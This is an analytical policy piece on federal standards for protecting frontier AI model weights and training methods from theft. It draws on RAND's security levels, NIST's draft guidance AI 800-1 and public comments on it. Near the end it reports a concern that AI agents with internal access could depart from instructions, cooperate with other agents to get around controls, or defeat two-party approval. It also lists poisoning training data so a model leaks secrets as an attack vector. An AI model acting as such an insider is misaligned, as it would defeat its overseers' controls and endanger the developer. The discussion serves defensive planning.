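A system at SL1 to SL4 should "likely" stop most attackers in its row. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those in its row, which is a weaker claim. Even SL4 is a demanding target, since the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind it is meant to stop.

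A federal standard should go beyond SL2, because RAND's threat model for that level leaves out insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks illustrate that risk.

The scale also assumes that skilled attacks require money and people. AI tools may weaken that link, as the Hacktron researchers' break-in at OpenAI suggests. If such tools let three people do the work of ten, attackers with the budget in one row will be able to carry out the attacks in the row below, and a standard based on the 2024 scores will be too lenient.

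### What SL3 and SL5 require

Each level includes everything in the levels before it. The table gives RAND's main measures for SL3 and some of those it adds at SL5.

| Area | SL3 | Added at SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A few tightly managed systems on dedicated devices | A completely isolated network |
| Access | Software interfaces that make copying hard; several people approve sensitive actions | Supervision of everyone who has physical access |
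| Staff | A program to detect insider threats | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |
| Suppliers | Security that matches the developer's own | Hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| Testing | Attacks by an elite outside team that can see the design and code | A continuing search for unknown flaws |
| Government benchmark | NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |
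| Independent layers of defense | Two | Eight |

SP 800-171, which Whitaker wanted the Commerce Department to require, is only one entry on the SL3 list. A developer could follow it and still lack the copy-resistant interfaces that RAND treats as a central defense against insiders.

SL4 sits between the two and moves important protections from software into hardware. One measure physically limits how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. Copying a two-terabyte file through a connection limited to one megabyte per second would take about 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. The model's text answers are much smaller and could still get through. The experts argued heatedly about this measure, with some considering it extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, and others considering it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

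SL5 calls for isolating a model's weights, but the weights of a commercial model cannot sit on a network with no outside connection, because customers reach the model over the internet. RAND recommended developing special hardware that would run a model and return its answers without exposing the weights, much as banks keep cryptographic keys inside sealed devices. A standard for SL5 published in 2026 tries to specify such protections.

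RAND (2024) separated what developers could do soon from what would take years. It gave them eight urgent priorities and judged most of them feasible within about a year:

- writing a security plan that covers the full range of threats to the weights;
- moving all copies to a limited number of monitored systems;
- reducing the number of people who can access them;
- making the interfaces to the model harder to steal through;
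- setting up insider-threat programs;
- building several layers of defense;
- hiring outside teams to simulate realistic attackers;
- adopting confidential computing, which protects data inside the processor while it is in use.

RAND considered the last of these harder than the rest. That year ended in mid-2025, and in April 2026 Senator Banks was still asking companies whether they could robustly secure their weights. RAND suggested that the most advanced measures, including isolated networks for training and research, might take five years to develop and deploy, or until about 2029. It doubted that companies would necessarily start without outside encouragement. This is one of the better arguments for a federal standard with deadlines.

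### How much the levels depend on judgment

RAND's feasibility scores are rough summaries of what experts said, not results from building a system at each level and attacking it. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The researchers overruled claims that an attack was infeasible when they knew of real cases. Fourteen of the 32 experts worked at frontier AI companies. They know the systems best, but their employers would also pay for the measures.

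The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed about whether the goals of SL4 and SL5 made sense. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some experts said the weights could not be safe unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

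RAND also found more agreement about which measures belong at each level than about which ones matter most. An official who wanted to reduce the burden on developers by shortening a level's list, such as SL3's, would therefore have little evidence about which measures to cut.

The researchers gave several reasons the scores might understate the threat. Several national security experts told them that most attacks by the best-resourced states never become public. States also reuse tools they have already paid for, so the price of developing an attack from scratch can make it look less likely than it is.

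RAND says its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime," and it takes no position on which level any model needs. A law that simply required SL3 would use a planning tool as a legal test, which RAND did not design it to be.

Still, SL3 is the most defensible starting point for a mandatory standard. It covers insiders, and the disagreements about it are small enough for a drafting committee to resolve. It would leave a serious gap, because it is not designed to stop foreign states, the thieves that most of the proposals in Congress focus on. A standard could reduce that gap by requiring developers to begin the slow work for SL4 and SL5, such as redesigning data centers, while they finish SL3. RAND gives similar advice to organizations that need to move up several levels quickly.

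### Weights alone, or code and methods too

RAND's 2024 report covers only weights, though it acknowledges that source code, architecture and training data also need protection. The 2026 report, published on July 20, extends the method to "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights include ways to train a model, improve it afterward and run it efficiently.

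A thief who steals a weights file has a working model at once, while one who steals a training method must still train a model, which takes chips, data and skilled engineers. A thief who has those can use the method in every later model. Weights are therefore more useful to a poorly equipped criminal group, while a rival state with large data centers might prefer the methods. This supports Whitaker's and Thiergart's concern about algorithmic secrets, but only for attackers equipped to use them.

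Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as before. Most also threaten weights, but six apply specifically to insights:

- getting an employee to reveal something in conversation;
- learning it from a former employee;
- reading it over someone's shoulder;
- surveillance from outside the company;
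- surveillance from inside it;
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away.

The experts worried most about people. They rated several attacks as feasible even for amateurs, including those that use exposed passwords or involve former employees, because these attacks depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) match the same classes of attacker and add to the measures for weights. Their main principle is compartmentalization, or dividing information so that few people know all of it. At ISL2, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, a ban on using personal devices for AI research, and limits on copying text and capturing screens. By ISL4, researchers must follow strict rules on foreign travel, have their publications reviewed, and report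 certain relationships. ISL5 can include on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work.

A company may choose different levels for its weights and its methods. For example, it might aim for level 4 for its weights but stay at ISL2 for its methods because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

The higher insight levels would be hard to put into a federal standard because nobody can make a complete list of what a company's researchers know, whereas an assessor can locate the copies of a weights file and test who can open them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organization to decide which insights are sensitive, so a company could pass an assessment by labeling very little as secret. Requiring companies to keep insights secret would also stop researchers from publishing some methods that would advance science. Protecting closed weights doesn't have this drawback,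 because their developer has already decided not to share them.

Some of the experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states.

A reasonable first standard would protect the weights at SL3 and add the ordinary measures from the lower insight levels for code repositories and training documents. Assessors can inspect both, and a thief who had the training code as well as the weights would be much better able to build the next model. Travel bans and on-site housing, if they are required at all, belong in a program that the government helps run.

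### Objections to the scope of NIST's first draft

There was already disagreement over whether a single standard could fit very different models in 2024, when NIST asked for comments on AI 800-1. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 members, objected that the draft assumed too much uniformity. SIIA (2024) pointed out that models range from fully closed systems to those with published weights and training data, and that they also differ in architecture, training and use. The group wanted practices suited to different types of models.

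Except for openness, those differences matter for misuse but hardly at all for theft. An image generator and a language model need different tests for dangerous abilities, but the same controls on storage and access protect both, because a thief copies both as files.

SIIA also warned that lawmakers had begun to write NIST guidance into law, as Colorado did. It asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance for them existed. That label would be useful for SL5 but harder to justify for SL3, since much of the SL3 list is established security practice.

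The sharpest criticism came from TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Jung (2024) argued that the draft's practices against model theft make no sense for open models, which anyone can already download. He also thought the draft as a whole discouraged open release. It told developers to widen access only after managing the risk of misuse, and it suggested safeguards such as returning to an earlier version of a model, which a developer cannot do once the public has copies.

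Jung contrasted this with a report that another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published four days after NIST's draft. NTIA recommended judging open models by the risks and benefits they add beyond those of closed models and other technology. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open models now or to rule out restrictions in the future. Jung asked NIST for separate guidance on open and closed models, or at least a clear statement of which practices apply to each.

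Jung is right about theft, and one sentence would fix the problem by saying that the standard stops applying to a set of weights when the developer publishes them. The exemption should begin at publication, not when a company announces its plans, because an open developer's weights are as secret as anyone else's until release and the company may change its mind, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship model. Jung's wider complaint is about when developers should release models at all, which a standard limited to theft need not address.

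NIST addressed some of these objections in its second draft, from January 2025. The draft expanded the guidance for other companies in the AI supply chain, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). SIIA had also asked for this change. The Federal Register notice (2025) describes two new appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) welcomed a clearer statement that the guidelines exclude some risks, such as biased models. Schuett and colleagues had asked NIST to clarify how a company can tell whether its own model falls under the guidance, but none of these changes does so.

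It is less clear how far NIST moved on open models. Like Jung, the AI Alliance had urged NIST to adopt NTIA's marginal-risk approach. The Alliance later said that NIST had accepted many of its recommendations, which suggests some movement, though the group was describing its own influence.

The revoked executive order no longer supplies a definition, so a new standard would need its own rule for what it covers. Congress would have to write that rule itself or name an agency to keep it up to date.

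## What NIST's draft guidance asks developers to do about model theft

Objective 3 of NIST AI 800-1 covers model theft in less than two pages of the first draft. Its main recommendation is that developers determine, before training a model, whether they can protect it from theft. NIST announced the draft on July 26, 2024, and accepted comments until September 9, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

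The guidance has seven objectives, each of which NIST calls an "aspirational outcome." For each objective, NIST suggests several practices for achieving it. Each practice comes with numbered recommendations and a list of documents a developer could share to show what it did. Developers can replace any practice with their own if they document the alternative in similar detail and explain why it works at least as well.

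### What counts as theft

In the glossary, NIST defines model theft to include unauthorized access to any information, such as code or weights, that "substantially aids" someone in recreating a model or its dangerous capabilities. The definition also covers bypassing security measures to use a model without authorization.

This definition covers an intruder who copies training code, and probably a criminal who uses a stolen access key. Distillation through fake accounts is harder to classify. The model's answers help a rival recreate its abilities, but it is debatable whether a customer who signed up under a false name had "unauthorized access" to those answers.

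This breadth is a problem when a developer estimates the chance of theft. A single figure for "the risk of model theft" would combine stolen keys, a common nuisance, with the theft of a closed frontier model's weights, which may never have happened. Separate estimates for weights, code and access would be more useful, although NIST does not ask for them.

### Planning before training

Suppose a company wants to train a model that it expects to be much better than its current one at finding software flaws. Under Objective 1, it starts by writing threat profiles. Each describes a dangerous capability, who might use it and what they could do with it. One might describe a criminal gang that uses the model to break into hospitals. The company then estimates the damage in each case. Since the model does not exist yet, the company has to predict its abilities by comparing it with similar models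 already tested.

Under Practice 2.1, the company sets a threshold for unacceptable risk for each threat profile. NIST tells the company to weigh the model's expected benefits when setting these thresholds.

Practice 2.2 calls for a company to write a roadmap covering a model and its later versions. If the company needs security to manage the risk of misuse, it sets security goals and dates for reaching them. It also plans how it will change course if the risk becomes unacceptable before the protections are ready. The roadmap serves as the documentation for this practice, and should record which protections the company expects to be feasible over time and what it will do if they prove inadequate.

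The roadmap is one of the more useful parts of the draft. If a company writes that its insider-threat program will be running in June and training will start in July, its staff can check in July whether both happened. But planning one or two models ahead may not be far enough, since RAND estimates that the most advanced protections will take five years.

### Practice 3.1: who might steal the model

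The company next assesses the risk of theft by each attacker, looking at the attacker's resources, motives, methods and skill. NIST cites RAND's 2024 report on weights at this point, so RAND's five classes of attacker are a natural place to begin. NIST also asks the company to consider three other things:

- how well it follows established cybersecurity practices;
- whether one of its own people might turn malicious or help an outsider;
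- whether to hire specialists to attack its systems and see how far they get.

For documentation, the company summarizes the evidence it collected, including the results of any test attacks. NIST only asks developers to consider such tests, so a company that ran none could still write a complete summary.

Tying the assessment to the threat profiles creates a deeper problem, because the profiles describe people who would misuse a model, and the thief may be somebody else. Whoever posted the LLaMA weights online in 2023 made them available to people who could never have broken into Meta. If a skilled thief might publish or sell a model, the company has to count the damage that much less skilled recipients could do with it. A company that considers only whether a lone amateur could steal the weights will underestimate the risk from amateurs, even if it correctly decides that he could not.

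The profiles may also overlook a thief who wants the model for profit. A foreign government could steal weights to help its own companies compete, which is a large part of what worries Congress. NIST's guidance covers deliberate misuse to cause harm, and commercial use of a stolen model fits awkwardly in that category, even though NIST includes threats to economic security. A company could follow Objective 3 faithfully and conclude that a commercially valuable but otherwise harmless model needs little protection.

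### Practice 3.2: a calculation with invented numbers

Practice 3.2 is the center of Objective 3. Before the company trains a more capable model, it combines the model's estimated dangers with the estimated chance of theft and compares the result with its own threshold. NIST does not specify how to combine them. The simplest way is to multiply:

$$R = p \times H$$

Here $p$ is the chance that someone steals the model, $H$ is the harm that would follow, and $R$ is the resulting risk. NIST gives no figures, so the ones below are invented. Suppose the company scores the harm at 100 on a scale of its own, puts the chance of theft at 8% and sets its tolerance at 3. Then

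$$R = 0.08 \times 100 = 8,$$

which is far above the tolerance. Under the first draft, the company should now adjust its plans or halt development until the risk falls to 3. The table shows some ways to pass.

| What the company changes | Chance of theft | Harm if stolen | Risk | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 100 | 8 | 3 |
| Its security | 3% | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| The model's dangerous abilities | 8% | 37.5 | 3 | 3 |
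| Both, by less | 5% | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Its tolerance | 8% | 100 | 8 | 8 |

Better security is the obvious remedy. The company could also make the model less dangerous by filtering its training data, as NIST suggests in an appendix, but in this case filtering might remove the skill the company wanted.

NIST tells developers to keep refining their risk thresholds and gives an increase in expected benefits as one reason to do so. This is troubling because a company could accept a higher risk of theft when nothing has changed except how much it expects to earn from a model, even though the public would bear much of the harm.

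If the tolerance $T$ stays fixed, the highest acceptable chance of theft is $T/H$. In the example that is 3%, and it would fall to 1% if the company's next model could do three times as much harm in a thief's hands. A company whose models keep getting more dangerous must keep improving its security or at some point stop building them. NIST also tells developers to revisit their estimates periodically, and before any decision that may greatly increase a model's dangerous abilities. The documentation consists of these risk assessments.

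### Where the 8% would come from

NIST gives no method for estimating the chance of theft. The result depends heavily on choices that it leaves to the company, beginning with the period of time. If 8% is the chance in one year and it stays the same, the chance over three years is

$$1 - 0.92^3 \approx 22\%.$$

Over four months it is about 2.7%, which would pass. The company could defend the shorter period by arguing that open models will catch up in about four months, as NIST's estimate for GLM-5.3 suggests for cybersecurity.

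The company also has to decide how to count attackers. Suppose it gives a criminal group a 1% chance of success, an insider 2% and a foreign intelligence service 5.2%. If the three act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$p = 1 - (0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.948) \approx 8\%.$$

Even if this company stopped all the criminals and insiders, its risk would still be 5.2, so it cannot pass without better defenses against a foreign state. But it could divide the foreign threat between two rival services with a 2.6% chance each. Each attacker would then score below 3, while the total remained about 8%. NIST asks for the "overall" risk from theft in Practice 3.2 but has developers set a threshold for each threat profile, so the text gives some support both to adding up the risks and to scoring each attacker separately.

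Test attacks would help, but not enough to prove a figure this low. To be 95% confident that an attack succeeds less than 3% of the time, the company would need to see about 99 comparable attacks in a row fail. Even then, it would have to guess how many real attackers will try.

In its comments to NIST, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wanted developers to adopt numerical thresholds, such as a promise not to release a model if the release has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to over 1,000 deaths. It admitted that no good methods exist yet for telling whether a developer has crossed such a threshold. For the most severe risks, MIRI would instead require the developer to make a positive case that the model is safe, and independent experts would assess that case.

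NIST came closer to a method in the second draft, in an appendix on the use of models for cyberattacks. For rare disasters, it suggests multiplying impact by likelihood, and getting both estimates from several independent experts or from studies of past attacks. A developer could use the same approach for theft. Ten security specialists might each estimate the likelihood separately, and the company could report the full spread of answers. If they ranged from 2% to 20%, the risk in the example would range from 2 to 20, which would be much more informative than a single 8. Past cases would help less, because no theft of this kind has been publicly confirmed.

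The estimate of harm is also uncertain. NIST acknowledges that it is hard to predict how a larger model will perform, or to tell from a test how much real-world damage an ability could cause. MIRI thought such uncertainties might be too large for the measurements to usefully guide decisions, and argued that uncertainty is often a reason for more caution.

The calculation is still worth doing, because once a company has written down 8%, others can ask why it did not write 20%. But it is a poor pass-or-fail test as long as the company being tested chooses the period, the list of attackers and the tolerance. A binding version would have to fix at least the period and the list of attackers, and have someone other than the company set or approve the tolerance.

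### Practice 3.3: keeping thieves out

The practice that deals with actual protection is the least specific. Its title asks for security "sufficient to prevent model theft," and its recommendations are mostly general:

- implement security practices against theft;
- where applicable, add measures suited to AI models;
- raise the level of security in line with the risk of misuse;
- protect against insiders;
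- consider adopting existing security standards;
- assess the risk again before development, if the earlier result was unacceptable.

In its draft guidance, NIST mentions, as examples, protections against moving large amounts of data out of a system and against extraction attacks, in which someone reconstructs part of a model from its responses. It also suggests limiting who can access the weights to reduce the risk from insiders.

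NIST's draft covers, at least loosely, five of the eight urgent priorities that RAND had published two months earlier, but Objective 3 does not mention moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems, building several independent layers of defense, or using confidential computing. The first omission is surprising, because a company that does not know where all its copies are can hardly estimate the chance that someone will steal one.

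NIST also asks for little documentation, only a summary of the measures the company has taken. A company could accurately write "we limit access to model weights" whether 20 people have access or 2,000. In Objective 7, NIST encourages developers to share such documents with people outside the development process, but they would learn little from a statement like that.

### What changed in the second draft

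NIST says more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. It rewrote Objective 3 for the second draft in January 2025, cutting its recommendations from 13 to nine.

| | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
| Practices | Three | Two |
| Comparison with a threshold | Before developing a more capable model | No separate step |
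| How much security | Sufficient to prevent theft | In line with the risk, "to the extent possible" |
| NIST documents named | None | SP 800-53 and the Secure Software Development Framework |
| Example of insider protection | Limited access to weights | Limited access or two-party control |
| When to adjust or halt | Until the risk of theft is within the company's thresholds | When the company learns that the risk has increased |
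| Last resort, in an appendix | Do not develop the model | Delay development |

Some of these changes improve the text. NIST replaced "model theft" with "unauthorized access" and distinguished it from "unauthorized use." An attacker who breaks into a system gains unauthorized access, while a customer who tricks a model into answering forbidden questions or violates its terms of service engages in unauthorized use. This distinction helps developers sort most cases, but it does not fully settle how to classify distillation, because NIST still lists extraction attacks among the dangers that Objective 3 should address, and the new glossary entry still covers information that helps someone recreate a model's capabilities.

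SP 800-53 gives developers a detailed catalog to work from. NIST asks a company to treat whether it follows the catalog as evidence when estimating the probability of unauthorized access. That is a sensible use, but NIST doesn't suggest how much compliance should change the estimate, so a company with excellent compliance still would not know whether to write 8% or 2%. For protecting models, NIST cites the same documents and asks developers only to "consider adopting" such guidance.

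Two-party control is an improvement because it is specific enough to test. An appendix to the first draft had already suggested requiring several employees to access a dangerous model together, mainly to stop staff from misusing it. NIST now lists two-party control among the defenses against theft by insiders, but offers it as an alternative to limiting access. A careful company would do both, because if 2,000 employees can each approve a copy, a thief needs to fool or recruit only two.

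NIST also made two improvements outside Objective 3. A company's plan should now include physical security where appropriate. A new section also suggests that cloud companies protect the weights they hold and discuss with developers how much protection is enough. The first draft mentioned cloud companies mainly as partners in releasing a model.

The most serious loss in the second draft is the comparison in Practice 3.2. The first draft asked companies to record a threshold for each threat profile and check the risk of theft against it before training. That threshold was easy to manipulate, but it would at least have been in writing. The second draft instead asks companies to consider risk in the context of their "risk tolerances" when planning protections, and Objective 3 no longer includes a separate comparison.

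NIST has kept the advice to halt but given it less force. In the first draft, NIST stated in the objective that a company should develop a model that depends on secrecy only if it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. NIST has since moved that sentence to the start of the last recommendation in Practice 3.2, and it says its recommendations may not be appropriate in every case.

The new trigger for halting helps a company that discovers an intruder in its network halfway through training. The company now has advice to adjust or stop until it has the risk under control. But it must know that the risk has gone up. Poor monitoring would keep it from finding out, and a risk that was too high from the beginning, such as the 8 in the example, might never increase. A final version should have kept both checks, one before training and another after any sign of trouble.

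"To the extent possible" is defensible by itself, because no company can guarantee that it will stop a top intelligence agency. Under the first draft, a company that could not provide sufficient security was supposed to wait. With the new phrase and no firm check before training, it can do its best and carry on. The standard in the practice's title is still security "sufficient to prevent unauthorized access," so the text now has two standards, and a developer under commercial pressure will prefer the easier one.

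NIST also softened the wording elsewhere. In five of the second draft's nine recommendations, it only asks developers to consider something, compared with four of the 13 in the first draft. It now suggests test attacks only "when relevant." In the appendix on mitigations, it replaced the option of not developing a model with the option of delaying it.

The objective in the first draft already applied only where preventing theft was necessary to manage misuse. Adding "if necessary" to the title makes this condition obvious to developers of open models, and NIST listed better guidance for these developers among its main changes.

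### How marginal risk affects the calculation

In the second draft, NIST also adopted the marginal-risk approach, which counts only the risk that a model adds. Abbate and Lekas of SIIA, among others, had asked for it, mainly to distinguish open models from closed ones. The approach also affects the risk calculation for theft.

Return to the imaginary company, with its 8% chance of theft and its tolerance of 3. Suppose that criminals could already do 70 of the 100 units of harm with open models. Only 30 units are then additional, and the risk becomes

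$$R = 0.08 \times 30 = 2.4.$$

The company now passes without improving its security. That result is correct if the estimate of 70 is right, because guarding a model does little good when thieves can download something nearly as dangerous. But the estimate is likely to be contentious, and the company has an obvious interest in a high one. The estimate also changes over time. If open developers stop publishing their best weights, each month of progress makes a stolen closed model more valuable relative to the open ones.

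NIST gives related advice in an appendix on chemical and biological weapons, where it writes that companies may not need the highest level of security for their weights unless they identify a threat from sophisticated attackers with large resources. That is reasonable for many models, but it is hard to see how a company with a frontier model could rule such attackers out. The advice also has the same problem as Practice 3.1, since a sophisticated thief might pass the weights to an unsophisticated terrorist.

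### What commenters asked for and what they got

MIRI welcomed the first draft and was especially pleased with the guidance on theft. It objected mainly to letting developers set their own thresholds. It preferred that qualified outsiders set or approve the thresholds, and wanted independent experts and the public to at least be able to criticize them. It also asked for "red lines," firm commitments to halt development or limit release if a model passes certain tests of dangerous ability.

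NIST adopted neither idea in the second draft. It removed the practice on thresholds rather than bring in outsiders. The draft's closest equivalent to a red line is a request that companies document "concrete steps" they will take if their protections prove inadequate, but companies can choose mild steps.

NIST moved toward MIRI's position on smaller points. MIRI had complained of overly optimistic language, and NIST added a note that developers may not be able to fully achieve some objectives with current science. MIRI also wanted developers to record how accurate their predictions about models turned out to be. NIST now suggests comparing past risk assessments with the actual effects of similar models, where that information is available. If companies did this for several years, their estimates of harm might become more reliable, though a record of misuse would be of little help in estimating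 the chance of theft.

MIRI and NIST disagreed about openness. MIRI wanted developers to publish their documentation by default, except where it would be dangerous. NIST added that companies may need to restrict sensitive details, and in some cases share them only with national security authorities. For theft, NIST is mostly right, because a public list of the weaknesses that a test attack exposed would help the next attacker. The company could still disclose that it ran a test, who ran it and whether it has fixed the problems.

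*A Response to NIST AI 800-1*, a comment from RAND, asked for more specific recommendations about threat profiles and risk thresholds. NIST made its guidance on profiles more specific by defining their four parts in the glossary and adding examples of different kinds of attacker for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, but it made its guidance on thresholds less specific.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked for more detailed guidance on theft in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*. NIST then named two documents and one more control but shortened the section as a whole. IAPS also asked NIST to organize the guidance around the life of a model, from the assessment before training to the analysis of incidents. NIST kept its seven objectives and added a diagram that matches them to stages of development. NIST notes that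 protection against unauthorized access may apply at every stage, a useful reminder for developers who think of security as something to finish before release.

The draft states more clearly which risks it excludes, a change the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed. This slightly affects how a company estimates the harm from a stolen model, because the company should leave out biased output.

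In its letter on the second draft, the Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a think tank, supported the recommendation on insiders and asked NIST to treat the AI model itself as a possible insider threat. It was concerned that increasingly independent AI agents with legitimate access inside a company might depart from their instructions and even cooperate with other agents to get around controls. It called this an emerging and underdeveloped area of research.

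The second draft's example of an insider is an "individual" who acts maliciously or helps an outside attacker, and most readers would take that to mean a person. An AI agent that can start jobs on the servers where the weights are stored has the kind of access that makes a human insider dangerous. It could also undermine two-party control if it can act through the accounts of both people who must approve a copy. IST suggested that the idea might fit best in Objective 6, which covers monitoring for misuse after release. Objective 3 seems better, because a company may give agents access to its internal systems long before it releases a model.

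### Whether NIST finished the guidance

NIST took comments on the second draft until March 15, 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed the Commerce Department to write guidelines of this kind. The revocation did not by itself prevent NIST from finishing, because NIST had also cited the National AI Initiative Act as a basis for the guidance, and that law was still in effect.

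It is unclear whether NIST ever finalized the guidance, and the most recent evidence is weak. Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, covered the first draft on the website of the company BABL AI. An update there dated March 2026 described the draft as "still an active and current initiative as of August 14, 2025." If this is correct, the project outlasted AISI's change of name and purpose in June 2025. The update does not show that anyone was still working on the text in late 2026, and it mentions no version after the January 2025 draft.

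Until NIST publishes a final version or withdraws the project, a developer that claims to follow NIST AI 800-1 should specify which draft it means. A developer following the first draft should be able to produce a threshold and an assessment of the risk of theft from before training began. It could follow the second draft without writing down a threshold or making a comparison with one.

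## How prescriptive the standard should be

A developer following NIST AI 800-1 decides for itself how much security is enough and how to provide it. The drafters of a binding standard would have to decide how many of those choices to take away. Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND, in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), sort the possible requirements into four types:

- Prescriptive requirements specify the measures and how to carry them out, down to details such as how to apply encryption.
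- Outcome-based requirements specify a result, such as deterring theft, and leave the method to the organization.
- Risk-informed requirements vary with the danger, so an organization that faces greater threats must do more.
- Hybrid requirements combine features of the other types.

A "risk-informed" standard can take two quite different forms. A regulator can sort organizations into tiers and set measures for each tier, which leaves them no more freedom than an ordinary prescriptive rule. Or each organization can assess its own risk and choose its protections to match. This gives organizations more freedom than an outcome-based rule, because they also decide how much protection is enough.

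### One requirement in four forms

The invented examples below all limit who can copy the weights.

| Form | How it might read | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | "No more than 20 employees shall have permission to copy the weights. The storage system shall block every copy until two of them approve it." | Count the accounts with permission, try to make a copy with one approval, and compare the log with the approvals on file. |
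| Outcome-based | "No person acting alone shall be able to copy the weights out of the systems that hold them." | Read the developer's security plan, judge whether it covers every route, and give a tester an engineer's account to see whether she can get a copy out. |
| Risk-informed | "The developer shall assess each year who might try to copy the weights, and shall limit copying in line with that risk." | Confirm that the assessment is recent, judge whether its assumptions are believable, and see whether the limits match its conclusions. |
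| Hybrid | "For any model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, the storage system shall block every copy until two authorized employees approve it. The developer shall also show that no person acting alone can copy the weights by another route." | Check the training records, test the approval system, and review the developer's evidence about other routes. |

Suppose a company's storage system always enforces the two approvals, but the technician who runs the nightly backups can restore one onto his own disk. The company passes the prescriptive version, which covers only the storage system. It fails the outcome-based version, but only if the inspector asks about backups. Under the risk-informed version, the result depends on whether the company counted its technicians as possible thieves. The second sentence of the hybrid version covers the backups, but someone still has to check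 them to find the problem.

The prescriptive version can also require controls that a company doesn't need. If a company kept its weights inside sealed hardware that cannot export them, it would easily meet the outcome-based version, but the prescriptive version would still require it to build a system for approving copies, even though nobody could make any.

### Evidence from other industries

Mitch and colleagues compared American rules that require private organizations to protect sensitive data or dangerous materials. They count seven sets of rules but list eight cases: chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear reactors, contractors with classified information, contractors with other defense information, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. They picked cases that differ in who runs the rules, what the rules protect and whether companies can opt out.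 They also interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, mostly to learn which controls AI labs find hardest and where the government could help.

This method can show how each set of rules works and what people complain about, but not which type of requirement best prevents theft. The researchers found little public data on how secure the covered organizations are and drew no firm conclusion on that question. The interviews are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because few of the interviewees worked at AI labs at the time and the researchers cite only three interviews when they compare types of requirement.

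No single type of standard was found to be best. Prescriptive rules were common where a failure would have severe consequences or where organizations run similar systems. Flexible rules suited industries whose members differ a lot, and several programs mixed the two.

The National Industrial Security Program, which covers contractors that handle classified information, is heavily prescriptive. Its manual sets out detailed procedures that every company seeking classified work must follow. The required protection rises with the classification, from Confidential through Secret to Top Secret. The government assigns the classification, so contractors cannot decide for themselves that a lower level is enough. One security manager said the lack of ambiguity made the program easier to understand and follow, while an industry expert thought prescriptive standards were too rigid to suit the variety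 of real workplaces. Following such detailed rules is also expensive. Many small businesses, particularly startups with fewer than 50 employees, report that these rules and the cybersecurity rules for defense contractors make it hard for them to enter federal contracting.

The payment-card standard, PCI DSS, is also detailed. Merchants, banks and payment processors handle the same kind of data, so the card industry could specify controls on network access, maps of how data moves, and testing procedures. But a company can depart from the text in two ways. If it cannot meet a requirement as written, it may use a "compensating control," a substitute that achieves the same objective. Version 4.0 of the standard added a "customized approach," which lets a company choose a different method of meeting a requirement's objective, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Understanding the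 New Customized Approach* (2022).

PCI SSC added this option because stakeholders wanted more flexibility. The extra freedom also caused confusion, so PCI SSC has since published guidance on the two options, which differ in purpose, in paperwork and in how an assessor checks them.

The layout of the card standard would suit a standard for weights. For each requirement, PCI SSC lists the prescribed rule, procedures for testing it, the objective, and guidance with examples. An entry on copying weights could list the two-approval rule, a test for it, and the objective that no one acting alone can take a copy. A company with sealed hardware could then skip the approval system and show an assessor that it meets the objective.

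The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards were more flexible. They applied only to plants that held certain quantities of high-risk chemicals. Those plants had to meet 18 performance standards, which included deterring theft, controlling access and securing computer systems. Each plant chose its own methods and described them in a security plan, which officials from the Department of Homeland Security reviewed and helped improve.

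The program became outdated despite its flexible wording. The department published its guidance on the 18 standards in 2009. According to Mitch and colleagues, a 2020 audit by the Government Accountability Office found that the department had not reviewed or updated the cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and that some plants considered the standards no longer relevant to them. The program's legal authority then expired in 2023.

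The researchers present the stale guidance as a weakness of federal leadership, but it also matters to the choice between outcome-based and detailed requirements. An objective such as "secure computer systems" never goes out of date, but companies still need guidance on what an inspector will accept, and that guidance goes out of date as fast as any detailed rule. An agency that chose outcome-based requirements to avoid the work of revising them would probably have the same problem with its guidance.

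### Clear rules or room to adapt

With a detailed rule, a company knows what to build and has little to dispute with an inspector. If the limit is 20 people with permission to copy the weights and a company has given it to 31, the company has broken the rule. If the standard only requires an adequate security plan and an inspector calls the company's plan inadequate, the company can hire experts who disagree.

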